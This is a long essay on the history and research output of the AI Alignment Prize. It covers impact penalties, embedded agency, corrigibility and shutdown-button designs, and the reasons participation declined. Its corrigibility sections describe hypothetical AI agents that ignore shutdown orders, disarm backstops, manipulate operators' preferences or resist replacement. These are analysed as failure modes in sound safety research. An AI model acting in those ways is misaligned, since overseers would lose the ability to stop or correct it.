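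*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that changes as the system runs, and it allows actions to be scored by measures other than attainable utilities. It adjusts λ using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that use a record of past errors to bound future ones. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is useful for a system that makes thousands of small decisions but much less useful against a mistake that can happen only once.

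Turner developed the work further in a doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which shifted the emphasis from broken vases to power. An agent that gains money, computers or control over people becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, so penalizing changes in attainable utility also penalizes gaining power.

Turner's later doubt about whitelisting also applies to AUP. If a reward function does not specify what a trained agent is trying to do, subtracting a penalty from the reward may not produce an agent that tries to keep its impact low. The agent may have behaved cautiously in training for some other reason. The grid-world results still hold, because those agents were simple enough for the researchers to see what they did, but generalizing from them to large neural networks is much harder than it appeared in 2018.

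### Agents inside the world

Someone playing a video game is outside the game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can rewire the player's brain. The player can also model the whole game without having to include themselves in the model.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), the paper version of Demski and Garrabrant's posts, calls this player Alexei. Most theories of rational choice describe someone in Alexei's position, as does AIXI, Hutter's model of a perfectly intelligent agent. Emmy, the other character, lives inside the world she tries to influence. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material as everything else in it, and can be damaged or changed by it. People and computers are like Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the difficulties this creates into four areas: decision theory, embedded world models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

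*Decision theory* is harder for Emmy because she cannot try out different actions in the same world. Alexei can treat the game as a function that turns each sequence of button presses into a result. Emmy's choice is part of her world, and if she knows enough about herself, she may be able to predict it. She then has to work out what would happen if she did something she is not going to do.

*Embedded world models* are models that have to fit inside the thing they describe. A complete map of a room, lying on a table in that room, would have to show the map, and on it a smaller map, and so on. Emmy's model likewise has to leave things out, the problem that led Kosoy to incomplete hypotheses. Emmy is also uncertain about facts that follow from what she already knows. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has enough information to find the best opening move, but nobody has the time to work it out.

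Kosoy's agenda also raised the problem of two agents that try to simulate each other. *Embedded Agency* cites a partial answer from 2015, the *reflective oracle* of Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Suppose Bob asks it which of two doors he will choose, then always chooses the door it didn't name. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle names each door half the time, Bob also chooses each door half the time, which is consistent with its answers. An ordinary computer program can't be a reflective oracle, but the idea shows that agents of equal ability can reason about each other without contradiction.

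*Robust delegation* concerns the agents that Emmy creates, including later versions of herself. She wants a successor that is cleverer than she is and has the same goals. But she cannot check its decisions in advance, because if she could predict all of them, she would already be as clever. People who build advanced AI are in the same position. The goal they give it is likely to be a proxy, so the problem includes Goodhart effects. Demski and Garrabrant cite Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on these effects, as well as Garrabrant's "Robustness to Scale".

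*Subsystem alignment* concerns Emmy's own parts. To solve a hard problem, she might search for programs that solve it, and the search might turn up one that pursues a goal of its own. A company has a similar problem when its sales department signs unprofitable contracts to meet a sales target. Emmy has to keep such parts weak, make sure their goals fit hers, or find a way to think without them.

### The five-and-ten problem

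A puzzle that decision theorists credit to the philosopher Gary Drescher shows how an agent that reasons about itself can choose badly. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it knows its own program. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". The agent then takes the $5 if x is larger than y, and the $10 otherwise.

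This can fail because of two facts about logic. First, in ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. For example, "If Paris is in Spain, I get nothing" is true because Paris is not in Spain. Second, by *Löb's theorem*, if a system of mathematics can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0". The agent can reason as follows:

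1. Suppose S is provable and the search finds the proof.
2. The program compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets 5.
4. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent knows its own program, so it can prove this much.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
7. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

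The final result is true. The agent does take the $5, and the claim that the $10 would have been worth nothing is true in the same empty sense as the claim about Paris. The agent can also prove the sensible statement, with 10 in place of 0, so its choice depends on the order in which it searches through proofs. But an agent that gives up half its money because of that order is not reasoning properly about its options.

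One remedy adds a rule at the start of the program. If the agent can prove that it will not take a certain note, it takes that note immediately. If its mathematics is consistent, it can never prove that it won't take the $10, so the argument fails. Slepnev, a judge of the entry, had explored proof-based decision theories that avoid the problem, though some difficulties with misleading proofs remained.

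Another remedy is to make the agent act at random occasionally, say 1% of the time, so that it learns from experience what each note is worth. This works for banknotes, but it works badly when an action succeeds only if the agent means to do it. For example, someone who has only ever stepped onto a tightrope by accident will conclude that tightropes always lead to a fall.

### Progress on embedded agency

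These remedies deal with particular versions of the puzzle. There is still no accepted general account of what an embedded agent should mean by "if I did this instead".

Hutter's AIXI had been the standard example of an agent outside its world. He returned to the question with a doctoral student in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which tried to turn the usual complaints about AIXI into theorems. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its observations and treats its actions as coming from outside. The paper concentrates on a variant that predicts its actions and observations together, as one history produced by one unknown program. This looks like a natural way to make the agent part of its world.

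However, it brings back a form of the five-and-ten problem. A system that can predict its own choices gives some actions a tiny probability, and it has very little evidence for estimating what would follow them. Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove that such failures occur, and they also assessed the progress of other AIXI variants towards a working theory. Their work makes the objections precise, so researchers can check whether a proposed repair removes them.

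Mathematical progress has probably been greatest on world models, through Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian theory of incomplete hypotheses. The five-and-ten problem and the problem of more intelligent successors are still mostly open.

Subsystem alignment reached a wider audience. Garrabrant co-wrote a 2019 paper with Evan Hubinger and three other researchers on *mesa-optimisers*, trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Machine learning researchers could work on this problem without accepting anything about Löb's theorem, because training a neural network is the kind of search for programs that worried Emmy. Subsystem alignment has also become the least abstract of the four areas, since large trained systems now exist.

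### Carey's three problems with shutdown

In 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues, including Armstrong and Yudkowsky, described what they wanted from a *corrigible* system. It should tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and preferably help. It should not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair its safety measures, or at least report when they break, and any new agents it builds should be corrigible too. This is hard to achieve because a system with almost any goal is usually better able to achieve it if nobody switches the system off.

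Armstrong had proposed one approach, called *utility indifference*, in 2010. Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it carries on and 2 if someone presses its shutdown button. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the designers add 8 points of compensation whenever someone presses it, the robot expects 10 either way. But this robot plans as if nobody will press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working, and it may build helpers that ignore shutdown.

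Counterfactual corrigibility, the subject of Carey's post, is a later version that makes the agent prepare for both cases. In a 2016 post, *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, Jessica Taylor explained it with a hidden three-sided die. With a tiny probability, the die jams the button so that nobody can press it. With the same tiny probability, it presses the button automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent cares only about the two rare cases:

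value = ½ × (success at the task if the button is jammed) + ½ × (success at shutting down if the button presses itself)

Guarding the button, pushing it or talking people out of using it makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to do any of these. It does have a reason to stay able to shut down.

Carey's post, "Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility", dealt with bad bets, defending against backstops, and overconfidence. Taylor had described problems that match the first two.

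The agent makes bad bets because it ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen. Suppose an operator is reaching for the button and has a 90% chance of pressing it. The agent plans as if the chance were 50%, whatever the operator is doing. Someone offers it a bet that pays $2 if nobody presses the button and costs $1 if somebody does. If money is equally useful to it in both cases, the agent expects to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. In fact it will lose 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 on average, so anyone with ordinary beliefs could drain its funds by repeatedly offering such bets.

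A *backstop* is a second way to stop the system if the first one fails. In Taylor's example, the operators will use bombs if the button does not work. Half of the agent's value depends on worlds where the button is jammed, and in some of those the operators press it, see nothing happen and use the bombs. Suppose the task is worth 100 points and the operators would use the bombs in 30% of those worlds, leaving the agent with no points. By disarming the bombs or persuading the operators not to use them, the agent gains an average of 30 points across the worlds where the button is jammed. It will therefore do so in the real world, even though the button works there. The operators could promise never to use a backstop, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic, and it would mean giving up a safety measure to make the theory work.

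Overconfidence had already been central to Carey's research. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined agents that follow instructions because instructions are evidence of what people want. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), from Russell's group at Berkeley, is one such design. These agents obey only while that evidence outweighs what they already believe.

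Suppose carrying on is worth +10 if it is useful and −10 if it is harmful, and shutting down is worth 0. The operator orders a shutdown in 90% of harmful cases and, by mistake, in 10% of useful ones. If the agent initially thinks useful and harmful are equally likely, the order lowers its estimate of the chance that carrying on is useful to 10%. Carrying on then has an expected value of −8, so the agent shuts down. If a programming error made it 99% sure from the start that its work was useful, the order lowers this only to about 92%. The agent still expects carrying on to be worth more than 8, so it ignores the order, even though operators who have made such an error are the ones who most need a shutdown command to work.

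### What later work made of corrigibility

Carey continued with Everitt, who had won the second round. Before them, researchers had compared designs by informal lists of good behaviour. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, gave conditions that someone could prove or disprove for a given agent. They called an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, so it shuts down whenever the person asks.
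- It ensures that the person is vigilant, so they ask whenever, as far as they can tell, carrying on would be worse for them than stopping.
- It is cautious, so that stopping it would not, on average, leave the person worse off than some neutral level.

Caution is meant to prevent an agent from making itself indispensable. If switching off a system would black out a city, a sensible operator will leave it running even if it behaves badly. Carey and Everitt suggested AUP as one way to encourage caution, because it favours small or reversible effects and does not require designers to know exactly what people value.

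Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does the person no harm on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping is never worse than neutral on average.

Their chatbot example shows that good results are not enough for control. Suppose a user is equally likely to enjoy a conversation (worth +1) or dislike it (worth −1), and ending it is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys the user and doesn't interfere with their judgement has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A second chatbot, which tricks users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask, also has an expected value of 0.5. But if the user comes to care only about the chatbot doing as they say, the second chatbot is worth −1, and the user has no way to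 make it stop.

None of the earlier designs met the definition without strong extra assumptions. Counterfactual corrigibility does so if indifference to the button is enough to keep people vigilant, but an indifferent agent has no particular reason to tell them what they need to know. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises reward subject to the three conditions. To check vigilance and caution, it needs to know what is good for the person, and they acknowledged that designers who knew this could build an agent to pursue it directly. Their definition was precise, but they had no practical way to meet it. Carey's Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), discusses where causal models succeed and fail as models of AI safety.

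Other researchers kept trying to repair the counterfactual method. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the AI contains two subagents, and each can veto any action. One plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button and the other as if somebody will. A commenter suggested adding a third subagent that bets against the others using realistic probabilities, which would deal with the bad bets. This addition might also give the system a reason to influence the button again, and the commenter had no good argument either way. Another reader pointed out that the subagent expecting a press would not object if someone removed the button, because it would still expect the press.

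*Stop button* moves the imagined change from the button to the operator's wishes. The AI plans for a case where people want to stop it and a case where they don't. This restores the link between what people intend and what the button does. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, the same writer accepted that Soares had raised a strong challenge to using the approach for anything beyond a stop button.

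Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, also proved theorems that help explain why the problem is hard to solve. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause the button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off, so a solution has to violate at least one of those conditions.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers a complete formal solution for the off-switch game, a simple model in which a person may switch off an agent that is uncertain what the person wants. The agent has five separate utilities in strict order of importance: deference to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, low impact and, last, the task. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure of deference. Low impact is a version of AUP that uses the agent's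 beliefs, so the design combines two of the fourth round's subjects, impact and correction. The proofs cover interactions of several steps and agents that see only part of their surroundings. They apply to an agent that already has these utilities, and training a neural network to have them is a separate problem.

Some readers doubt that any of this theory applies to present AI. In the comments on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a critic argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, seemed to fit the theory's description of a system that should resist being replaced, and invited anyone to predict that it would hack its developer to prevent its replacement. The critic thought the theory mistook a mathematical ideal for a description of how intelligence works. This is a fair challenge to the claim that every capable agent will fight for its goals. It is weaker evidence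 about systems that could win such a fight, and the theorems apply only to systems that weigh up outcomes consistently.

### Dai on unsafe humans

In "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", Dai questioned the assumption behind corrigibility that the person giving the orders is worth obeying.

Machine learning systems often fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People's moral instincts developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and AI could take people far outside that range by quickly giving them enormous power or by inventing pleasures nobody can resist. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what someone likes best might in effect be searching for adversarial examples to that person's values. It might also come up with a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical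 argument.

Other people's AI systems could deliberately manipulate a person's values. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop most of their moral development.

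Dai illustrated the weakness of instinct with the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious have accidentally evolved. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first makes a difference if they never intend to resume it, and whether it matters if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Always leaving the game on is not a safe default, since it may waste resources that could do more good if used differently.

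One reader objected that instinct protects people from the dangers of reflection, since a person may instinctively reject mass murder even when a grand theory supports it. Dai came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other. Another reader expected people to notice through explicit reasoning when something was wrong, since it has helped them cope with environments very unlike those in which they evolved. Dai replied that reasoning may eventually succeed but often goes wrong for a long time, and that cults and Nazism show how far other humans can already exploit it.

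A more philosophical objection was that it is unclear what human values could get wrong, since they are themselves the standard, whereas a classifier's label for a picture can be compared with the right one. One possible answer is that people can regret what they have come to want, as Armstrong's smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. This covers many cases, but not someone whose values have changed so thoroughly that they feel no regret. A later commenter pointed out that one ethical system can regard a change as corruption while another regards it as improvement.

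Dai also sketched a partial solution. An AI's ultimate goal could refer to idealised humans, such as computer copies of people living in a safe and familiar virtual community where nobody can manipulate them. Running such copies would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime. If those people became corrupted, the AI might eventually manage without them and work out what the idealised humans would have wanted.

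One reader would have trusted real people in a new situation more than idealised people who had to imagine it. The reply was that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement. Slepnev had noted that the idealised people might realise they were probably in a simulation and behave differently, and Dai had pointed out that they might look after themselves instead of the real people they were standing in for.

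The remaining idea was that if AI speeds up work with checkable answers much more than it speeds up philosophy, people will acquire new powers faster than they learn how to use them. It is easy to test whether a new battery works, but very hard to test whether a theory of justice is right.

One commenter was evidently Christiano, since he described himself as one of the main people pursuing a leading approach to alignment. He agreed that people behave badly on some inputs and supported work on the problem, but thought his own time was better spent on building an AI that tries to do what its user wants. Dai's claim was stronger. Dai had pictured people as having bugs in rare cases, but the comparison with machine learning changed that picture to one where people behave sensibly only in a small region of inputs and badly all around it.

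Later work on corrigibility has not removed the problem. An agent that meets Carey and Everitt's definition does not use threats or deception to avoid shutdown, but they noted that it could still influence a person's mood and preferences if it did enough good to compensate. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. Training a language model to be less sycophantic addresses a small, measurable part of what worried Dai, but it depends on experts who can recognise a bad answer, and in the situations Dai described, the experts' own judgement may have failed.

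## Why entries fell and the organisers stopped

In March 2018, a few weeks before the second round closed, Mowshowitz posted a reminder to enter. He called the first round a smashing success but warned that entries were coming in more slowly for the second. He worried that a second contest would seem less exciting than a first, even with more money on offer, and admitted that the organisers had not done enough to tell people the prize was continuing. He asked readers to repost the reminder.

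The round nearly caught up and closed with 37 entries, but the third drew only 12 participants. Mowshowitz and Slepnev hoped a longer fourth round would reverse the fall, but it drew 10 entries. In their closing notice of January 2019, Mowshowitz and colleagues wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work. But participation had slowed from round to round, and they did not think it was worth continuing the prize in its current form.

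### Fewer entries, more money for each

The decline is odd because the average payout per entry rose. The table shows the payout per entry in each round and adjusts the number of entries for the length of the round.

| Round | Entries | Entries per 30 days | Share that won | Average payout per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 40 | over 20 | at most 15% | at most $375 |
| 2 | 37 | about 15 | 14% | about $405 |
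| 3 | 12 (participants) | about 5 | 17% | about $833 |
| 4 | 10 | about 2 | 40% | $2,000 |

The average payout in the fourth round was more than five times that in the first, while entries arrived at less than a tenth of the rate. Entrants could not know these averages in advance, but the organisers published the number of entries and the awards after each round. After the third round, potential entrants could see that the prize money had fallen by a third and the number of entries by much more.

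The fall between the second and third rounds is probably smaller than it looks, because the organisers counted entries in the second round and participants in the third. LessWrong's summary page lists all four figures as entries. At least one person sent several entries in the second round. If participants in that round sent an average of 1.5 entries each, the 37 entries came from about 25 people, and participation fell by half instead of two-thirds. They would have had to send about three entries each for participation not to have fallen at all.

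### Why people stopped entering

Slepnev thought novelty had attracted many people to the first couple of rounds and then worn off. This is plausible, but novelty would probably fade most between the first and second rounds, and the big drop came between the second and third. The prize may also have used up a stock of unfinished work. Mowshowitz wrote in the March reminder that Garrabrant's winning post, and many others, would probably have stayed in a drafts folder without the prize. Authors might have submitted most of their old drafts in the first two rounds, leaving fewer for the third.

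The third round also accepted posts from earlier in the year, so an author with a suitable post only had to send a link, but few did. Lack of time to write cannot explain why people with finished posts didn't enter. They may not have heard about the round, or may have thought they had no chance.

Several people who commented on the closing notice from Mowshowitz and colleagues thought they had no chance of winning. One suggested that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early on, then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. The figure of 30 is just the drop in entries between the first and fourth rounds, and nobody knows how many of the early entrants were beginners. But the commenter had felt this way during the second round, and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only motivation.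 Another had come to think that entering wasn't worth the trouble, since most awards went to people with a certain standing who would have done the work anyway.

The awards give some support to this view. In the first round, researchers at MIRI and FRI received $11,000 of the $15,000, and two independent researchers shared the rest. In the second round, the last before participation fell sharply, people at research institutions received $14,000 of the $15,000, and Zhu, the only unaffiliated winner, received $1,000.

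Repeat winners also make the averages in the table misleading for newcomers. In the second round, Garrabrant and Kosoy received $6,000 between them, leaving $9,000 for the other 35 entries, or about $257 each. Both entered the third round too. Kosoy won $7,500 and Turner won the remaining $2,500, which is $250 for each of the other 10 participants. In both rounds, someone who had never won could expect less than the first-round average of up to $375. In the fourth round, Carey and Dai won $5,000 between them, or $625 for each of the eight entries without a previous winner. The newcomers' average had risen, but most of them had already stopped entering.

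One commenter wondered whether people had also disliked competing with experienced researchers who already had funding. Another, who worked on LessWrong, had not entered because a winning entry seemed to require about a month of work, and believed that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had the financial support to do so. Turner, a newcomer who had won with his work on whitelisting, replied that he had developed the idea in his spare time while doing coursework and research on designing molecules. He had spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on it over a few months.

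Low prize money can explain why the prize never attracted many professionals. If an entry took a month, the average payout was less than 4% of the monthly rate of Christiano's grants in the first round and 20% in the fourth. But low prize money does not explain the decline in entries, since the money per entry was rising.

Slepnev doubted that more money would have helped. He thought people would not usually work for a mere chance of money unless the sum was "stupidly large", which would cause other problems, and that ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. A commenter objected that nobody had tried large sums hard enough to know. In 2022, Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours on a preliminary investigation of a prize of tens of millions of dollars or more. The investigator expected little difference in submissions between a prize of $100 million and one of $1 billion. A colleague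 suspected that the people most attracted by money might not be the best researchers, since those with established careers in computer science probably earn well already. This agrees with Slepnev's view, but is weak evidence about a prize that paid its best winners $7,500, because an increase to $75,000 could let a student afford to spend a summer on an entry.

Slepnev thought the real solution was more prestige, which is hard to create without already having some. Some winners did care about recognition. In a comment on the second results from Mowshowitz and colleagues, Everitt agreed with Maxwell that it was more important than the money. Losing entrants received no recognition, such as a place on a shortlist or an honourable mention, although Mowshowitz and colleagues asked them not to be discouraged when announcing the first results.

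Poor publicity may have contributed too. *From Announcement*, by Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, gave the first results on the EA Forum in three short paragraphs that left out the winners' names. The only comment was a request to include them. One potential entrant had forgotten about the prize until the closing notice appeared. There is no record of how widely the organisers advertised each round, so it is hard to say whether the later ones reached fewer people.

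The fourth round was more than twice as long as the third but attracted slightly fewer entries, which counts against the organisers' theory that the rounds were too short. Even with the extra time, one person who wanted to enter missed the deadline and had planned to compete in the next round. The limit of one entry per participant can't have caused the main drop, because it took effect only afterwards. It also makes little difference to the comparison between the last two rounds, since the figure for the third is already a count of people.

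Discouragement fits the timing best, though entries may also have fallen because people ran out of old drafts to submit. But the direct evidence for discouragement is a handful of comments from people who still read LessWrong a year after the prize began. Turner suggested that the organisers survey the applicants, since his own experience might not be typical. Asking people who had entered once why they did not enter again could have distinguished between the explanations fairly easily.

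### Slepnev's reasons for stopping

Slepnev proposed ending the prize, and the others agreed. Speaking only for himself, he said his main reason was that a project that isn't growing is no fun to work on, even when the cause is important. He thought they had to either cancel the prize or change it so that it would grow, and he had no good ideas for changes.

He also expected each drop in entries to lead to another. "Nobody will do good AI safety work just for a chance at 5K dollars", he wrote, so the prize depended mainly on prestige. Winning against 40 entries is more impressive than winning against 10, so if entries fall, the award becomes less prestigious and people have less reason to enter the next round.

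Someone who was probably one of the three people behind the prize commented that the prize was still a good way to spend money and that the main constraint was time. Another commenter asked whether this meant the judges' time, the participants' or the first commenter's own, and got no answer. LessWrong's summary page describes it as the organisers' time.

Besides reading entries, the organisers sent feedback, answered questions and arranged payments, but much of this work should have shrunk as entries fell. Ten entries take less time to judge than 40, unless they are much longer. The time required is therefore a better argument against expanding the prize than against continuing with a small one. Slepnev's loss of enthusiasm is a stronger reason for stopping, because the prize had no organisation behind it that could have given the job to someone else.

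### The case for carrying on

The most persistent critic in the comments under the notice from Mowshowitz and colleagues thought four rounds were too few to establish a trend. The critic suggested that the first two had attracted unusually many people, and that 10 or 12 entries might be normal for a prize of this size. The critic also argued that entries should level off above zero, because each person who drops out improves the odds for those who remain. If a round ever produced nothing worth an award, the critic added, the organisers could cancel the prize then and lose very little.

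The critic and Slepnev were describing two parts of the same sum:

average return to an entrant = money paid / number of entries + value of the recognition

When entries fall, the average payout per entry rises but the prestige falls. With a pool of $10,000, a fall from 12 entries to six raises the average payout from $833 to $1,667. Participation keeps falling only if potential entrants value the lost prestige more than the extra $833. Someone like Everitt might, but a student without funding probably wouldn't.

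But fewer entries improve a person's odds only if the entrants who left might have won. If beginners leave and established researchers stay, a beginner considering entering faces the same strong rivals as before, so their chance of winning doesn't improve even though the prize money per entry rises.

The last two rounds do not show clearly whether participation was levelling off. The number of participants fell only from 12 to 10, but the number per month fell by more than half. The totals are the right comparison if people respond to a deadline, since each round is then one opportunity however long it lasts, while the monthly rate is right if people enter whenever they finish something. Another round of the same length would have cost about $10,000 and helped to distinguish these possibilities.

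Another commenter thought the organisers had judged the prize by the wrong standard. On this view, a small number of people produce most of the valuable research. At first, a prize will mostly reward people who are already good and would have done the work anyway, which looks like a waste of money. But other talented people gradually notice the steady reward for good work and spend time learning enough to compete, which could easily take more than a year. It would be reasonable to expect newcomers to beat the best existing work within about six months only if progress on alignment were fairly easy and many people were capable of it.

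The commenter therefore wanted organisers to commit to a prize for a substantial period when they announce it, so that people would start on ideas that take six months to develop. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize instead announced one round at a time, and the longest lasted only five and a half months. A doctoral student had hoped to enter later in the degree, when there would be more worth writing up, but by then there would be no prize.

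As the commenter acknowledged, such a commitment would take money and put trust at risk. The money would have been manageable, since two rounds a year at the announced minimum of $10,000 would have cost $100,000 over five years, and the organisers paid out $60,000 in 14 months. They would also have had to keep working on the prize after they stopped enjoying it, or find successors. If they had broken the promise, people would have been less likely to believe the next one.

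In July 2026, Delaney's *AI safety prizes* proposed a much larger version of the idea, a billion-dollar fund that would pay for good work done in each of ten years. Ten successive juries would reconsider each year's work and award $10 million each time, so the last payments would come in year 20. Researchers could plan around the fund only if they trusted juries that nobody had yet chosen.

### Proposals for a different prize

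The simplest proposal was to accept nominations, so that authors would no longer have to enter their own work. This might bring in modest authors and people who had not heard of the prize. But submitting a link was already easy. Readers would also probably nominate well-known researchers more often than beginners, which could make the discouragement worse.

The critic who wanted the prize to continue also proposed replacing the rounds with continuous awards. Judges would pay for any advance, at any time, that passed a subjective threshold of quality. Nobody would miss a deadline or wait until the last day to see what others had written. The critic hoped there would be enough prizes for a productive researcher to live on. At the rate of Christiano's grants, a researcher would need to win $120,000 a year, twice what the AI Alignment Prize paid out in total. The judges would also have to be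 available all year, which is a drawback if time is the main burden.

In a later comment, the critic suggested two separate prizes. One would be a conventional award designed to bring prestige to the field. The other would run continuously and provide income for people who had trouble getting it elsewhere. Its judges would subtract any salary, grant or other prize the author had already received for the same work, which would address the complaint about salaried competitors. The subtraction would be hard to calculate, however, because if a MIRI researcher writes a blog post over a few weekends, it is not obvious how much of their salary paid for it.

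Other suggestions were meant to help beginners. The commenter who worked on LessWrong proposed smaller awards for good attempts that did not succeed. Another commenter concluded from Turner's account that the money would do more good if it brought new people into the field. This commenter thought a competition was the wrong way to do that, because beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single chance at a large one, and suggested that a fairly flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. In 2022, *Notes on how prizes may fail* recommended many small awards for honourable mentions, start-up money for promising teams, and a large effort to explain the judging in advance.

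Mentors might also receive a share. In one version, an experienced researcher would get a smaller prize if a newcomer's entry described substantial help from them. Entrants could cheat by naming a friend, though the proposer was unsure how serious a problem this would be. In another version, each person could win a flat prize of a few thousand dollars only once, but could then earn somewhat smaller sums when people they had mentored won. This would give past winners a reason to bring in competitors.

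A forum user called Raemon replied that most people able to mentor were already doing so. Another commenter doubted that money could change this, since mentoring takes senior researchers away from their own research and from evaluating grants. That commenter thought it would be better to have senior researchers teach teams instead of individuals, let newcomers help each other, write better introductory material, and have mentors from other fields teach general research skills.

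The next comment, evidently by Kosoy, showed that at least some mentoring capacity was going unused. She could spend about four hours a week mentoring people interested in her research agenda, but did not know how to reach them. Readers advised her to write a post offering it. A prize would not have helped her reach them, and she did not need one to make the offer.

One commenter thought AI safety camps were already a significantly more effective use of money than the prize, but gave no evidence. They had two or three other ideas but would share them only in private.

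### The missing write-up

Mowshowitz promised in the comments to write up the lessons of the prize within a month, and asked people to pester him if he did not. One reader reminded him 12 hours before the month was up and asked him to address the questions Slepnev had left open. The reader was puzzled that all three people behind the prize had engaged so little with suggestions, given how important it was to find better ways of funding alignment research.

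More reminders followed. Eventually someone looked through the posts Mowshowitz had published since January, could not find the write-up, and asked whether it had appeared. Nobody answered, and Mowshowitz seems never to have published it. He and Slepnev were best placed to say how many first-round entrants came back, how many hours the judging took, and what result would have persuaded them to continue.

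## Whether the prize produced work that would not otherwise exist

The prize may have led people to do work that they would otherwise have done later or not at all. Most of the evidence on this comes from comments under the prize's announcements, since there is no survey of entrants or write-up by the organisers. Two of the 14 winners, Garrabrant and Kosoy, wrote in those comments that the prize had got them to write something.

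### What participants said

When Garrabrant submitted *Goodhart Taxonomy*, he thanked Mowshowitz and Slepnev for motivating him to write a post he had been putting off. After Mowshowitz and colleagues announced that he had won, a reader asked whether the entries would have appeared anyway. Garrabrant replied that his had sat in his drafts folder for months, 20% written, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He also thought writing it had started him writing in public and led to his later posts.

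A comparison with the shorter version Garrabrant had already published shows roughly what the prize added. By his account, that version had one fewer category, no names for the categories, fewer examples and nothing about remedies. The basic idea therefore existed before the prize, but the names proved useful to other researchers, including Gao and colleagues, who relied on them to interpret their experiments with reward models. Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper grew out of the comments under the winning post, so it too might not exist without the prize.

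Kosoy wrote under the closing notice, Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), that without the prize she would probably not have written her essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, or would have written it only much later. She is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, partly for objective reasons and partly because of what motivates her. The essay has no new theorems, but she felt it suited this prize. In hindsight, she considered it worth the time regardless of the prize.

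The prize mainly changed what seemed worth publishing to Kosoy. She was already working full time on the mathematics, and for the prize she wrote an explanation of it that other people could argue with.

Some people who did not win also credited the prize. "Friendly AI via Agency Sustainment", a first-round entry, began as an idea its author had been considering for several months, and the competition prompted him to develop it and write it down. Shipman revived a blog. After the first results, another reader reported finally putting some real effort into alignment, and was confident that the money was not the reason. The reader's best guess was that the prize had helped by signalling that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs. It also helped that one of the winners was someone the reader had argued with on LessWrong and thought of as an equal.

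In other cases the prize led to effort but no entry, or to neither. One reader started working through the philosophical literature on reference (how words and thoughts pick out things in the world), intending to rush a little to make the second deadline, but found no idea worth a post and submitted nothing. Another reader considered writing more for the prize money, but "ultimately didn't do any more (counterfactual) work!"

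These statements were voluntary. People who wrote because of the prize had a reason to thank the organisers publicly, while those who would have written the same post anyway had no particular reason to say so. But the prize may also have motivated people who never commented, especially those who entered by email.

Garrabrant's and Kosoy's accounts are fairly credible. Garrabrant told the judges about his earlier version before they had decided, which could only hurt his chances. Kosoy wrote after the prize had ended, when there was nothing left to win. But both were guessing what they would have done in different circumstances, and a draft that is 20% written in November may still be finished the following year.

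The testimony is good evidence that the prize produced some work that would not otherwise exist, but it does not show how much. The two posts won $12,500, about a fifth of the total. The other four-fifths also helped attract entrants, since nobody knew in advance who would win.

### The dispute over a paper already under way

The sharpest disagreement over whether the prize produced new work concerned the second round's first prize. A commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's results announcement saw no point in rewarding Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper if the goal was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened. The paper was already under way and happened to come out while the round was open.

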